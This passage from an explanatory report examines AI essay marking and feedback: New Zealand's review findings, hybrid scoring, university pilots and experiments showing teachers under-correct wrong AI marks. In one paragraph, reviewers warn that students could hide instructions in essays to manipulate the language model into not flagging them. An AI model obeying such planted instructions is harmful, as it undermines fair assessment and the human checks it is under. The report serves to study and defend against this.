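QWK was lower for female students than for male students in the first review, but exact agreement was almost the same, at 79.3 per cent for female and 80.0 per cent for male students. A narrower spread of marks among female students could explain the difference in QWK. By 2026 the gap had nearly closed, although the data did not record a gender for almost half of the responses.

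Dong and Darr found no substantial bias by gender, ethnicity or social background. However, in all 20 comparisons by ethnicity or social background, the gap between the two groups' average marks was slightly wider under the model than under the markers. The largest increase was 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is too small to matter for most students, and the comparisons overlap, but the pattern is consistent enough that NZQA should keep watching for it.

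#### Three criteria that behave like one

The model distinguishes poorly between three of its four criteria. Its marks for content, language and structure had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with each other, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human marks. A human marker might praise a student's ideas and criticise the organisation, but the model usually gives both much the same mark. This does little harm in a pass-or-fail test, because the total can still be sound. It would be more serious if a school used the separate marks to decide what a student should work on.

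#### What the reviewers recommended

Dong and Darr judged that the model was fit for continued use with human checks. NZQA planned to send markers about 30 per cent of the May 2026 scripts: roughly 5,500 with low-confidence or safety flags, up to 1,000 with very high or very low marks, and about 10,000 near the pass boundary. Dong and Darr's agreement figures come from this selection, so they don't show how accurate the model was across all scripts. They suggested adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, possibly with two markers for each. Texas already has a much larger random sample.

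They also found that some of the human checking was wasted. In the second sitting of 2025, 1,360 responses, about a quarter of the low-confidence group, were empty. Software could easily have removed these and made room for real essays. The share of scripts sent to markers is therefore a poor measure of how much useful checking they do.

Another recommendation was to guard against hidden instructions in essays. NZQA had said in 2025 that these could not affect its commercial engine. But the new system uses a language model to help decide which essays to flag, and Dong and Darr warned that a student might manipulate the model into not flagging an essay.

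Because agreement on scripts near the pass boundary was high, they suggested that NZQA could send fewer of those scripts to markers, or have markers review the machine's scores instead of marking blind. Either change would save time, but if markers saw the scores, their judgements would no longer be independent, and NZQA would lose its best evidence of whether the model was still accurate.

### Second readers and sole markers

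Admissions and language tests have used other arrangements for longer. The table compares hybrid scoring with these arrangements, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani described them in 2020.

| | What scores the essay first | Which essays a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Machine | A random tenth, plus unusual and low-confidence essays |
| New Zealand | Machine | Those near the pass boundary, with low confidence or with extreme marks |
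| GRE and TOEFL | A person and a machine | All |
| Pearson Test of English | Machine | None as a matter of routine |

When the machine is a second reader, it replaces one of two markers, and another person usually marks the essay if the two scores differ widely. This protects candidates better than hybrid scoring, because a person reads every essay, but it saves markers much less time. It also doesn't catch an error that the person and the machine both make, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

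When a machine is the only marker, nearly all the protection has to come from testing the engine beforehand and monitoring it afterwards. Machine-only marking is easier to defend in a test of English than in a history exam, because grammar and vocabulary are part of what the English test is meant to measure. Many candidates can also choose a different language test, while a pupil in Texas cannot choose a different state exam. England's rule against machines as sole markers would bar the Pearson arrangement from regulated qualifications, and probably also the marking in Texas and New Zealand, where no person reads most of the scripts.

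### What the adopters have in common

Texas and New Zealand both set short, standard tasks with fixed mark schemes and receive very large numbers of typed answers. Each of Texas's essay questions drew between about 358,000 and 479,000 responses, so having people mark a few thousand essays to train an engine took little effort by comparison. Both places have also published detailed evaluations, including unfavourable results.

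An English exam board also has large numbers of candidates, but it has no marked answers on the first day. The Texas and New Zealand systems suggest two ways round this. Texas has markers score a sample of live answers, retrains the engine on them and rescores everything. New Zealand trains its model on answers to earlier questions and applies it to new ones under the same mark scheme. Neither method would solve the problems of handwriting or of long essays that test subject knowledge.

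New Zealand did not require its AI marking system to be able to explain each mark before adopting it. NZQA had built a component that used a language model to explain scores, but when ClearPoint examined the system in late 2025, nobody had thoroughly tested whether the explanations were reliable. ClearPoint warned against systems that perform well but operate as "black boxes", and called for much better documentation. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* quotes ClearPoint's second review, from August 2026, which found that NZQA had largely addressed the earlier recommendations. The reviewers had originally judged the model ready for live use because of its agreement with markers and the human checks.

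NZQA has been careful about extending machine marking. Klinkum wrote in 2025 that the literacy standard suited it better because the standard was tightly defined, and that it was too early to say how widely ordinary end-of-year exams could use it. NZQA planned pilots with old scripts from some of those exams. Dong and Darr advised that every new subject would need its own training data, validation and fairness tests.

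Standard tasks and large numbers of students do not guarantee that a test will adopt machine marking. Australia's national school tests, NAPLAN, have both, but Klinkum noted that Australia had abandoned an early attempt at machine marking in 2017 and 2018, and that people were still marking all the written responses in March 2025.

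## Sending machine feedback through a marker first

In Texas and New Zealand, a machine awards marks and people check some of them. Morris and Morris proposed a more cautious arrangement, in which a machine comments on a student's work and a marker checks every comment before the student sees it. Universities and schools have since tried several versions of this, but they have found out more about how much time it saves than about whether it improves learning.

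### The St Andrews system

In the first part of the chemistry exercise, students found a research article in a database and recorded its reference in two formats, along with its citation count and its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite the journal. In the second part, they summarised the article in an abstract.

The system used simple rules to mark factual answers. A number within 10 per cent of the correct answer got full marks, and one between 10 and 25 per cent out got half marks. For references, the software measured how similar the student's text was to the correct version and gave full marks for a similarity above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. It then picked a comment from a prepared list, such as "That is the correct Impact Factor, Well done!" A reference with one wrong digit could probably still get full marks, because the error would barely lower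 its similarity, even though the exercise was partly about exact formatting.

The abstracts were harder to assess because the 207 submissions covered 21 articles, so there was no single model answer. Morris and Morris assessed structure instead. They trained BERT to label each sentence as background, technique or observation (which included results and conclusions), using 20,000 medical abstracts from the PubMed database whose sentences were already labelled. BERT labelled 92.0 per cent of sentences correctly in the tenth of the material they kept back for testing.

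They did not measure its accuracy on the students' sentences, and it could well be lower, because chemistry students don't write like medical researchers. Even at 92 per cent, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in a six-sentence abstract is:

1 − 0.92⁶ = 0.39

If an abstract has only one sentence about technique, mislabelling that sentence makes it look as if the student left technique out.

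| Share of sentences in | Background | Technique | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' abstracts | 49.9% | 11.5% | 38.6% |
| Published medical abstracts | 19.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% |

BERT assigned the sentences in 71.5 per cent of the students' abstracts to only two of the three classes. Morris and Morris concluded that students dwell on background more than authors do when summarising their own work. That is plausible, but medical abstracts may simply give more space to methods than chemistry abstracts do. Running the classifier on the published abstracts of the 21 articles would have been a fairer comparison.

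The pattern also has a simpler remedy than automated comments. The question only asked students to summarise the paper "in abstract form", and Morris and Morris accept that students need clearer instructions on good structure. If most of a class leaves out the same thing, a lecturer can explain it once before anyone starts writing.

### Two printed examples

The system used the labels to choose its comments on an abstract, on the principle that a good abstract has sentences of all three kinds. The paper doesn't give the exact thresholds, but it includes two examples.

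The first is an abstract about a new way of making nitro-anilides, compounds used in drugs, dyes and explosives. BERT labelled four of its six sentences as background, one as technique and one as observation. The system's three comments praised the "good amount of detail" on background, suggested saying more about "the Techniques the model uses" and recommended a clearer discussion of the conclusions.

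The advice on technique is reasonable, but a marker would want to change all three comments. The article is about a chemical reaction and has no "model", so that word looks left over from a template. Praising the background is odd because, according to the paper, the students' main fault was including too much of it. The third comment goes beyond what the system could measure, because counting sentences about results doesn't show whether they are clear.

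In the second example, a student wrote that an article had 10 citations. The system gave no marks because its answer key, drawn from the most common responses in two years of submissions, listed 42. But citation counts rise over time, so the student may have copied the right number on the day. A marker who knew the date of the search could have spotted this, while a student who saw only the comment might have assumed they were wrong.

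The system had no way of noticing whether a student had misunderstood the chemistry. Feedback on content was still the marker's job.

### The proposal in stages

Morris and Morris wanted to reduce the human role gradually:

1. The machine's comments go to markers, who check them, add comments on content and send the result to students.
2. Confidence in the comments grows as markers use them.
3. Students get comments immediately and without a marker, ideally on a first draft they can still improve.
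4. Automated marks may follow eventually.

They also thought the comments could help a tutor choose tutorial topics or see early on which students needed help, without being sent to students. These are probably the safest uses, since a tutor could ignore a bad suggestion.

The paper does not test the proposal. Morris and Morris evaluated the comments by hand because the submissions came with no human feedback for comparison, but they reported no figures for quality. They did not time markers with and without the comments, compare the feedback before and after checking, or find out whether students who received it wrote better abstracts. They also set no standard for moving from one stage to the next.

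### Comments from rules and comments from language models

The St Andrews comments follow an older approach. Jong, Kim and Ri (2023), in *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring*, explain that most such systems score several qualities of an essay and match each score with a prepared sentence. One program, Criterion, told students with low scores that their essay "Lacks organization, and is confused and difficult to follow". Another system asked questions such as "Are the ideas developed correctly?" A third identified a student's best and worst sentences by removing each one in turn and seeing how the score changed.

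A language model writes new comments for each essay. It can discuss content, quote the student and suggest a better example, none of which the St Andrews system could do. It can also be wrong about the subject or the essay. The University of Southampton's *GenAI-assisted marking* warns staff that AI makes mistakes even when they give it information to work from, and that its comments are often generic unless someone edits them or writes detailed instructions.

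A department can read every comment a rule-based system could produce before term starts, so markers only have to check that each one fits the essay. Nobody has seen a language model's comments in advance, so a marker has to check every statement against the student's work.

Developers have begun to measure whether such comments are any good. Jin and colleagues drew up a checklist of 166 yes-or-no items covering four things: whether comments deal with all the relevant qualities, whether they give evidence, whether they are faithful to the essay and whether they are safe. A second language model checks the comments against the list. In training, the share of items satisfied counts towards the model's reward:

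total reward = reward for an accurate mark + share of checklist items satisfied

Jin and colleagues included the second term because training a model only to give accurate marks can make its comments worse. In a comparison on 240 essays, people preferred the comments of a model trained on both marks and comments to those of a model trained on marks alone. Accurate marks still carried more weight in the reward. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of one mark reduced the reward by 2 points, while perfect comments added at most 1. A university can't assume that the system with the best agreement figures also writes the best feedback. A good checklist score also doesn't show that students can use the comments.

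### How much time checking can save

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, describes a lecturer who has 50 essays of 1,500 words to mark and writes 200 words of feedback on each. That is 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. Having a machine draft the feedback saves most of the writing, but the lecturer must still read every essay to check that the comments are true.

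It also adds something to read. In the OpRaise study, language models wrote three to eight times as much feedback as markers did. On Copeland's 50 essays, that would be 30,000 to 80,000 words. Suppose the lecturer reads 250 words a minute and composes 25:

| | Reading essays | Writing comments | Reading machine comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer alone | 300 min | 400 min | – | 700 min |
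| Machine comments, 600 words each | 300 min | – | 120 min | 420 min |
| Machine comments, 1,600 words each | 300 min | – | 320 min | 620 min |

The speeds are invented, and the totals leave out time spent correcting the comments. But they show why limiting the length of comments matters, and why a lecturer might be tempted to skip the essays. Reading only the shorter comments would take two hours, but the lecturer would have no idea whether the comments were right.

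Queen Mary University of London has published one of the few measured time savings. *EduMark AI*, by Deepshikha, describes a system that the university's School of Engineering and Materials Science built using ChatGPT. Staff gave the model mark schemes, feedback templates and examples of work at different grades, then ran it alongside human markers on more than 200 lab reports, essays and posters. Marking 40 reports took about 230 minutes with AI and 610 without it, a saving of 62 per cent.

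That is under six minutes a report, down from about fifteen. Deepshikha does not say how this time was split between reading the reports and the "Educator Review" stage, in which staff can change the comments before releasing them. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,500-word report would take all six minutes. Either the reports were short or the reviewers did not read them closely, and how to interpret the time saved depends on which is true.

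Like the models in the OpRaise study, EduMark gave weak work slightly too many marks and strong work too few. Its comments were clear and quick, but sometimes lacked the encouragement and guidance that staff would have given. Deepshikha, who leads the project, reports that students praised how specific the comments were and concludes that they got "better feedback", though the account includes no blind comparison with staff comments. Queen Mary University of London's *Delivering rubric-aligned real-time feedback with EduMark AI* reports that students valued the system as a supplement to educators' feedback.

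Saving time on one task does not always shorten the working day. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that half of the teachers in one study thought AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their work. The figures cover all uses of AI and rely on teachers' own estimates, so they are only a rough guide to marking.

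### What the Jisc pilots found

Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports universities and colleges with digital technology, began the largest British trial of checked feedback in autumn 2025 and ran it for a year. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that 38 institutions took part, using three educational tools called Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. A second strand tested general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot. By March 2026, ten universities were trying Graide, according to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026).

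Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to oversee any marking or feedback that involved AI, which proved difficult. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule describes how the AI's comments had influenced some educators' judgement, and a risk that checking would shrink to a glance before clicking "next". Staff had joined the pilot to reduce their workload, and there was little point in using AI if they put a lot of effort into reviewing both the work and the comments, so Moule doesn't attribute the problem simply to laziness. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reported, based on the early results, that the tools might not save academics any time in the long run.

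Moule's preferred solution, called dual marking in the pilot, reverses the St Andrews order. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing any machine comments, then reads the AI's draft feedback and gives the AI notes on both the work and the draft. The AI uses these notes to write a second version. The educator concentrates on how well the piece works overall and what stands out, while the AI goes through the criteria and writes up the details.

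This also answers part of Copeland's main objection, which is that students come to university for their lecturers' expertise and lose it if AI drafts the feedback with little input from those lecturers. Under dual marking, lecturers contribute their expertise at the start. They must still read every piece of work properly, so dual marking can save time only on writing the feedback.

Graide compares a new piece of work with earlier ones and suggests comments the educator made on similar work. It doesn't use a large language model. The educator wrote the comments and knows they are sensible, so only has to decide whether they fit. The St Andrews system is similar, but Graide builds its list of comments from real marking. It should work best when many students make the same mistakes. An unusual essay would have few useful precedents, and the system could repeat an educator's bad habits as well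 as the good ones.

Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) favours starting with formative work, where students can still act on the comments and a mistake does them less harm. Jisc published a fuller report on 3 November. Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells analysis of student comments, summarises the strongest uses in that report as limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes and organising feedback. If that summary is right, AI was most useful in a year of trials for writing up what a marker already thinks, which is a smaller role than Morris and Morris had in mind.

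### Markly and more rounds of drafting

Singapore's Markly is closer to the St Andrews proposal, and teachers who use it have spent the time it saves giving more feedback. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. The education ministry told Tushara that teachers review, edit or reject every suggestion before students see it and remain responsible for the feedback they send.

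Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher at Canberra Secondary School, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could imitate his style. Markly then generated comments on his students' drafts of a social media post, including corrections of language errors and suggestions such as how to explain a point without sweeping statements. The class was on its sixth draft two weeks after finishing the first. Ghazali estimated that marking six rounds by hand would have taken nearly a whole term instead of three weeks.

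Markly's main benefit was that students got comments while they could still use them. Comparing it with ordinary marking would miss this, because no university lecturer marks an essay six times. Morris and Morris hoped for the same benefit at their third stage, but with Markly a teacher was still in charge. Ghazali leaves Markly's grading feature switched off so that students concentrate on improving their work, and grades the final version himself.

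The teacher also has to check the feedback in each of the six rounds, which for a class of 35 would mean 210 sets of comments in three weeks. Tushara doesn't report how often Ghazali changed or rejected the AI's comments. One of his students, Chloe Loh, told Tushara that the AI sometimes used complicated terms, whereas her teacher knew her weak spots and explained them in a way she understood. The ministry is still assessing the pilot and has not yet reported whether students' writing improves.

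### Human and machine judgements at No More Marking

No More Marking, which has assessed more than 3 million pieces of writing for schools in England and Wales since 2017, uses comparative judgement. Judges see two pieces of writing at a time and decide which is better, and software combines their decisions into a ranking. Some of the judges are now AI, and schools choose how many. In the recommended arrangement, teachers see every piece twice, which takes them 10 to 15 minutes. If that covers a class of 30, a teacher would make 30 comparisons at 20 to 30 seconds each. A teacher may be able to choose the better of two short pieces in that time, but couldn't check a page of comments.

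The company's newer system is for mock exams in GCSE English. As No More Marking's *Double Marker* explains, AI ranks all the scripts, and teachers each mark the equivalent of six or seven, using the exam board's mark scheme and without seeing the AI's results. Software then fits the AI's ranking to the teachers' marks, which corrects the AI if it is too harsh or generous overall. The software also flags large disagreements, and a senior marker can override the AI. Fourteen schools tried the system in June and July 2026, and the company planned to run it in 50 that autumn.

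The design makes sense because untrained language models tend to be better at ranking essays than at using a mark scale. But fitting the scale can't correct a wrongly ranked script that no teacher has read.

Schools also get detailed AI comments on pupils' answers, in an arrangement nearly opposite to the St Andrews proposal. Teachers' judgements help to set the marks, but none of the 12 steps in the guide has a teacher check the comments before No More Marking delivers them. Schools can still check the comments before passing them on.

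### Whether students learn more

Good feedback can help students a great deal, and bad feedback can do harm. Islam, in *AI for Marking*, cites a well-known 2007 review by Hattie and Timperley for both points. Comparisons of human and machine comments have had mixed results, and they don't show what happens when a marker has checked and added to the machine's comments, as Morris and Morris proposed.

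More comments do not necessarily produce more learning. Naomi Winstone, an educational psychologist at the University of Surrey, led a study arguing that tools which only generate comments turn feedback from a "process" into a "product", according to Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*. On this view, students learn by working out what a comment means and acting on it. Markly's repeated drafts make this part of the work, but it is often missing when comments arrive with a final mark, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

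The most worrying result comes from a randomised trial of an AI assistant for teachers, which is broader than feedback alone. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* that some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools were given the assistant while the others taught as usual. Kirschner adds in *Efficient ≠ Good* that the trial covered 14 schools and that the assistant ran on GPT-4o. The trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over ten weeks in 2025.

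Students whose teachers had the assistant became slightly less motivated, by 0.11 standard deviations. If motivation follows a normal distribution, an average student in the AI group would rank at about the 46th percentile of the other group. Students also found the classes less enjoyable and less interesting. Average attainment did not change, but FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that scores on external exams fell among students whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

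Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, so the trial does not show that AI comments on essays reduce motivation. The researchers also did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say why motivation fell. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft while weaker ones used it unchanged. If markers did the same, checking would be least effective among weaker markers, because they would be the most likely to let a poor comment through. This is worth testing directly on feedback.

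Other trials have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them without it. Those who had used AI scored higher and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a gain. Neither trial contradicts the Turkish one, since the tools and users were different. Contractor and Reyes's findings probably mean that feedback which rewrites a student's paragraph will teach less than feedback which helps the student rewrite it.

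### Records that would show the comments have earned trust

Morris and Morris expected confidence to grow with use, but people can get used to a system without finding out whether it is reliable. A university that wanted to move from their first stage to their third would need evidence. Student Voice AI sensibly suggests keeping the educator's first notes, the edits to the draft and the final feedback together. A fuller set of records would include:

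- what the marker did with each machine comment (kept, reworded, corrected or deleted) and why, with false statements counted separately from matters of taste;
- what the marker had to add, judged against notes made before seeing the draft, since a draft can be accurate and still miss the essay's main problem;
- the total time, including setting up the system and reading the students' work;
- what students changed in response, and how well they did on a later task without help;
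- all of these for strong and weak work separately, and for different groups of students.

A low deletion rate is encouraging only if markers were checking properly, because markers who had stopped reading would also delete little. Comparing the draft with a marker's earlier notes is harder to fake, which is another advantage of dual marking.

The sample also has to be large enough. If 1 per cent of all comments were seriously wrong, markers who checked 300 chosen at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no serious errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. So if they found none, the university could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, but not that it was much lower. If 200 students received five comments each, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean nearly ten serious errors among the 1,000 comments. That might be acceptable on a practice draft, provided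 students knew that no one had checked the comments and could ask a person about them.

The evidence also goes out of date. The St Andrews classifier would stay the same until somebody retrained it, but Islam points out that companies update their language models, which can change performance on the same task. A department that had spent a year checking one version would need to check at least a fresh sample from the next.

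Records about comments can't justify the fourth stage, because a marker may approve every sentence of the feedback and still disagree with the mark. The University of Cambridge (2026) also reported the OpRaise team's view that a person should always decide the final mark. A university that still wanted to go further would need a separate test, with markers scoring a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's marks.

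## Whether a human check catches the machine's errors

Morris and Morris's proposal assumes that a marker who sees a wrong comment will correct it. Hybrid scoring and the legal requirement for a real human judgement depend on a similar assumption, that people will correct wrong marks. The largest direct test so far suggests that people correct a wrong mark only partly, even when the right one is easy to work out.

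### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 already on it. The 5 was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, choosing at random. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

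gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3. The table shows the average gaps, and the last column adjusts for differences between the teachers.

| | "A colleague gave this 5" | "An AI gave this 5" | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a gap 22 per cent larger, is the adjusted estimate, while the raw averages differ by about 14 per cent. Both amount to a difference of two or three tenths of a mark out of ten.

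The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient mark, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 0.6 smaller to 0.4 larger under the AI label.

The size of the teachers' errors under both labels may matter more than the difference between them. Even with a checklist that revealed the answer, the teachers gave marks that were 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one on average. Their errors were larger when the mark they saw was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whoever they were told had given it. But every group saw a 5 before marking, so the experiment can't show how much of the error the 5 caused, and some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10.

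### Why the label might matter

Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers had rated the marker who gave the 5 on qualities such as ability and responsibility. In the researchers' analysis, ratings of ability accounted for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks, and ratings of responsibility for about 47 per cent. These shares overlap, so they can't be added.

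There are two reasons to doubt this account. Teachers gave the ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, even when the mark was harsh, so it is hard to argue that they deferred to it because they thought it more able. This gap was smaller when the AI's mark was harsh, so strictness may have helped its reputation without raising it above a colleague's.

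Scepticism about AI did not protect students. Megalokonomou said that teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). So a university can't assume that staff who dislike AI marking will check it carefully.

The label's effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Many university lecturers would fit that description, but the paper advises caution because the uncertainty ranges overlap for some of these comparisons.

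### What the experiment leaves open

The teachers responded to a label rather than a working system. They had no explanation of the mark and no record of the AI's past accuracy, and each judged only one piece of work. Completing the survey typically took about seven minutes and earned a charity €0.50, so they had little reason to think hard about it. Real essays don't come with a checklist, which could make errors harder to spot or lead markers to rely more on their own judgement.

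The researchers registered their plan in advance, which normally protects against choosing a favourable result afterwards. The public part of the registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. It doesn't mention the division into harsh and lenient marks on which the main finding depends, though the non-public part may.

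Two further trials could fill the most important gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to compare teachers who see no suggested mark with teachers who see an AI's mark, with or without a reason for it. Some of the AI's marks would be wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten script, some with help from a chatbot designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither registration includes results.

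### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a mark or comment already on the page on the judgement of the person checking it. Suppose a marker would have given an essay 58, but sees the machine's 68 first and settles on 62. The marker has moved four of the ten marks between the two:

pull = (62 − 58) / (68 − 58) = 0.4

Anchoring on the machine's mark is not always a mistake. If the machine were as accurate as the marker and made unrelated errors, a mark halfway between the two would usually be more accurate than either. Anchoring does harm when the machine is wrong, and it also makes the university's records understate the disagreement. They would show a gap of six marks when the marker's own view of the essay was ten marks away from the machine's.

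The machine's influence on a marker can be measured only if the marker's first judgement is recorded. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, asked participants for an estimate, then showed them an AI's prediction and asked for a second estimate. It counted a case as automation bias, meaning undue reliance on the machine, when a participant changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. Researchers could do the same with essays.

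Advice from a machine can improve people's decisions overall and still cause some mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with AI, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

### Why checking is a different task from marking

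Williamson warns that people who are good at a task may be less good at checking it. The risk is greatest when most of the material is correct and the process lets the checker skip the thinking the original task required.

A marker has to work out what an essay argues, compare it with the mark scheme and choose a mark. Someone checking a machine's mark of 62 can do something easier and judge only whether 62 looks reasonable. For many essays, 57 or 67 would look reasonable too, so the checker can approve a wrong mark that they would not have given themselves. More accurate machines may make errors harder to catch, since a marker who has approved 50 good marks in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

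Reminding people to be careful seems to help only a little. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of those warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those not warned. But the warned group's estimate of how often it was wrong was not significantly higher, and people who notice errors don't necessarily correct them. BrainFacts reports that reminding people that they were responsible for a hiring decision did not reduce their deference to an AI tool, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did. Separate marks for each criterion might help markers in the same way, by giving them something specific to disagree with.

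### How markers handle machine comments

The teachers in the Greek experiment saw only a number. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied a system much closer to the St Andrews proposal. They built FeedbackWriter for an American economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each criterion, the system highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment stayed empty until a teaching assistant filled it, so no draft was sent by default.

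The assistants overrode 11.3 per cent of the system's judgements, so they were not approving everything. The number of errors they missed can be roughly estimated from another part of the study, in which an expert judged 60 essays on 35 criteria each and agreed with the same kind of automated judgement 84.6 per cent of the time. If the expert was right, about 15 per cent of the machine's judgements were wrong, and the assistants changed about 11 per cent. Even if every change was correct, about a quarter of the errors remained, or one or two per essay. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of essays and the expert may also have made mistakes.

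Overrides on first drafts fell from 4.7 per essay in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second, which Lu and colleagues attribute to clearer criteria. The rate had hardly changed between the first and final drafts of the first assignment, which supports their explanation over growing carelessness, another possible cause. The assistants' scores were also more consistent with each other when they used the system. Their scoring may have improved, or the system may have influenced them all in the same way.

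Students who received the checked comments improved their essays more, scoring about 5 percentage points higher on the revised version. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the revisions were judged by an AI scorer that worked in the same way as FeedbackWriter and used the same criteria. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people marked without knowing who had received which comments.

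*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Princeton that dealt with anchoring more directly. Eleven teaching assistants marked homework in a machine learning course and had to click "Done Grading" before they could see any machine comment. A machine-drafted comment then appeared for a random half of the submissions. Feedback was optional, and a draft made the assistants about 11 percentage points more likely to write some. They generally edited the drafts instead of copying them.

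The drafts also worked as a check on the assistants. In 3.9 per cent of cases, an assistant who had read the draft would have given a lower mark. Several said the drafts helped them find mistakes they had missed, and one compared the draft to "an attention check". Nobody tested whether the lower marks would have been fairer, so some may have been the result of anchoring on the draft. There is some evidence that such corrections can be right. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), language models gave homework lower marks than a human marker did, and a comparison of the errors each had recorded suggested that this was mainly because the marker had overlooked real mistakes.

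### What a real check costs

Neither of these trials saved any time. A calculation with invented figures shows why this is likely when markers do the job properly. Suppose a lecturer has 200 essays and spends 20 minutes on each, 15 reading and judging it and 5 writing comments. A machine draft cuts the writing to 2 minutes but takes 1 minute to check.

| | Time per essay | Time for 200 essays | Saving |
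|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer alone | 15 + 5 = 20 min | 66 h 40 min | – |
| Reads fully, edits the draft | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 min | 60 h | 10% |
| Skims the essay and the draft | 5 min | 16 h 40 min | 75% |

The lecturer who skims saves 50 hours but no longer judges the essays, while the careful lecturer saves less than seven hours. Their comments will probably look equally polished, so a manager who sees only the comments and timesheets would think the lecturer who skims is more efficient.

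In this example, writing took only a quarter of the time, so a saving of more than 25 per cent can't come from writing alone. A university can apply the same test to its own pilots by recording staff reading times before introducing the machine.

Universities should measure these times rather than rely on staff estimates. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study of software developers who took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since then, but people may be no better at judging how long their work takes.

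### Five ways to organise the check

The next table again assumes 200 essays and 15 minutes to read and judge each. The number of essays in each check is also invented.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker records a mark, then sees the machine's | Machine errors and some of the marker's own | Errors that both make | 50 h |
| The marker and machine mark separately, and a second marker reads the 20 essays on which they differ most | Large errors by either | Errors that both make, and small ones | 55 h |
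| Markers read the 60 essays nearest a boundary | Errors most likely to change a result | Large errors that put an essay far from the boundary | 15 h |
| Organisers plant 20 wrong marks among those to be checked | Careless checking | The machine's own errors, unless the checker finds them | 5 h to establish the right marks, plus the check |
| A marker scores 20 random essays without seeing the machine's marks | General harshness or leniency, and frequent errors | Most individual errors | 5 h |

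#### Marking before seeing the machine's mark

According to Williamson, having a person review every machine mark brings "No efficiency gain" and a risk of anchoring. A university that pays for a full reading anyway loses almost nothing by asking the marker for a mark before showing the machine's. The software has to enforce this order, as the Princeton button did, because a marker in a hurry will be tempted to look. The marker may still move towards the machine's mark afterwards, but the first mark will be on record.

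#### Comparing separate marks

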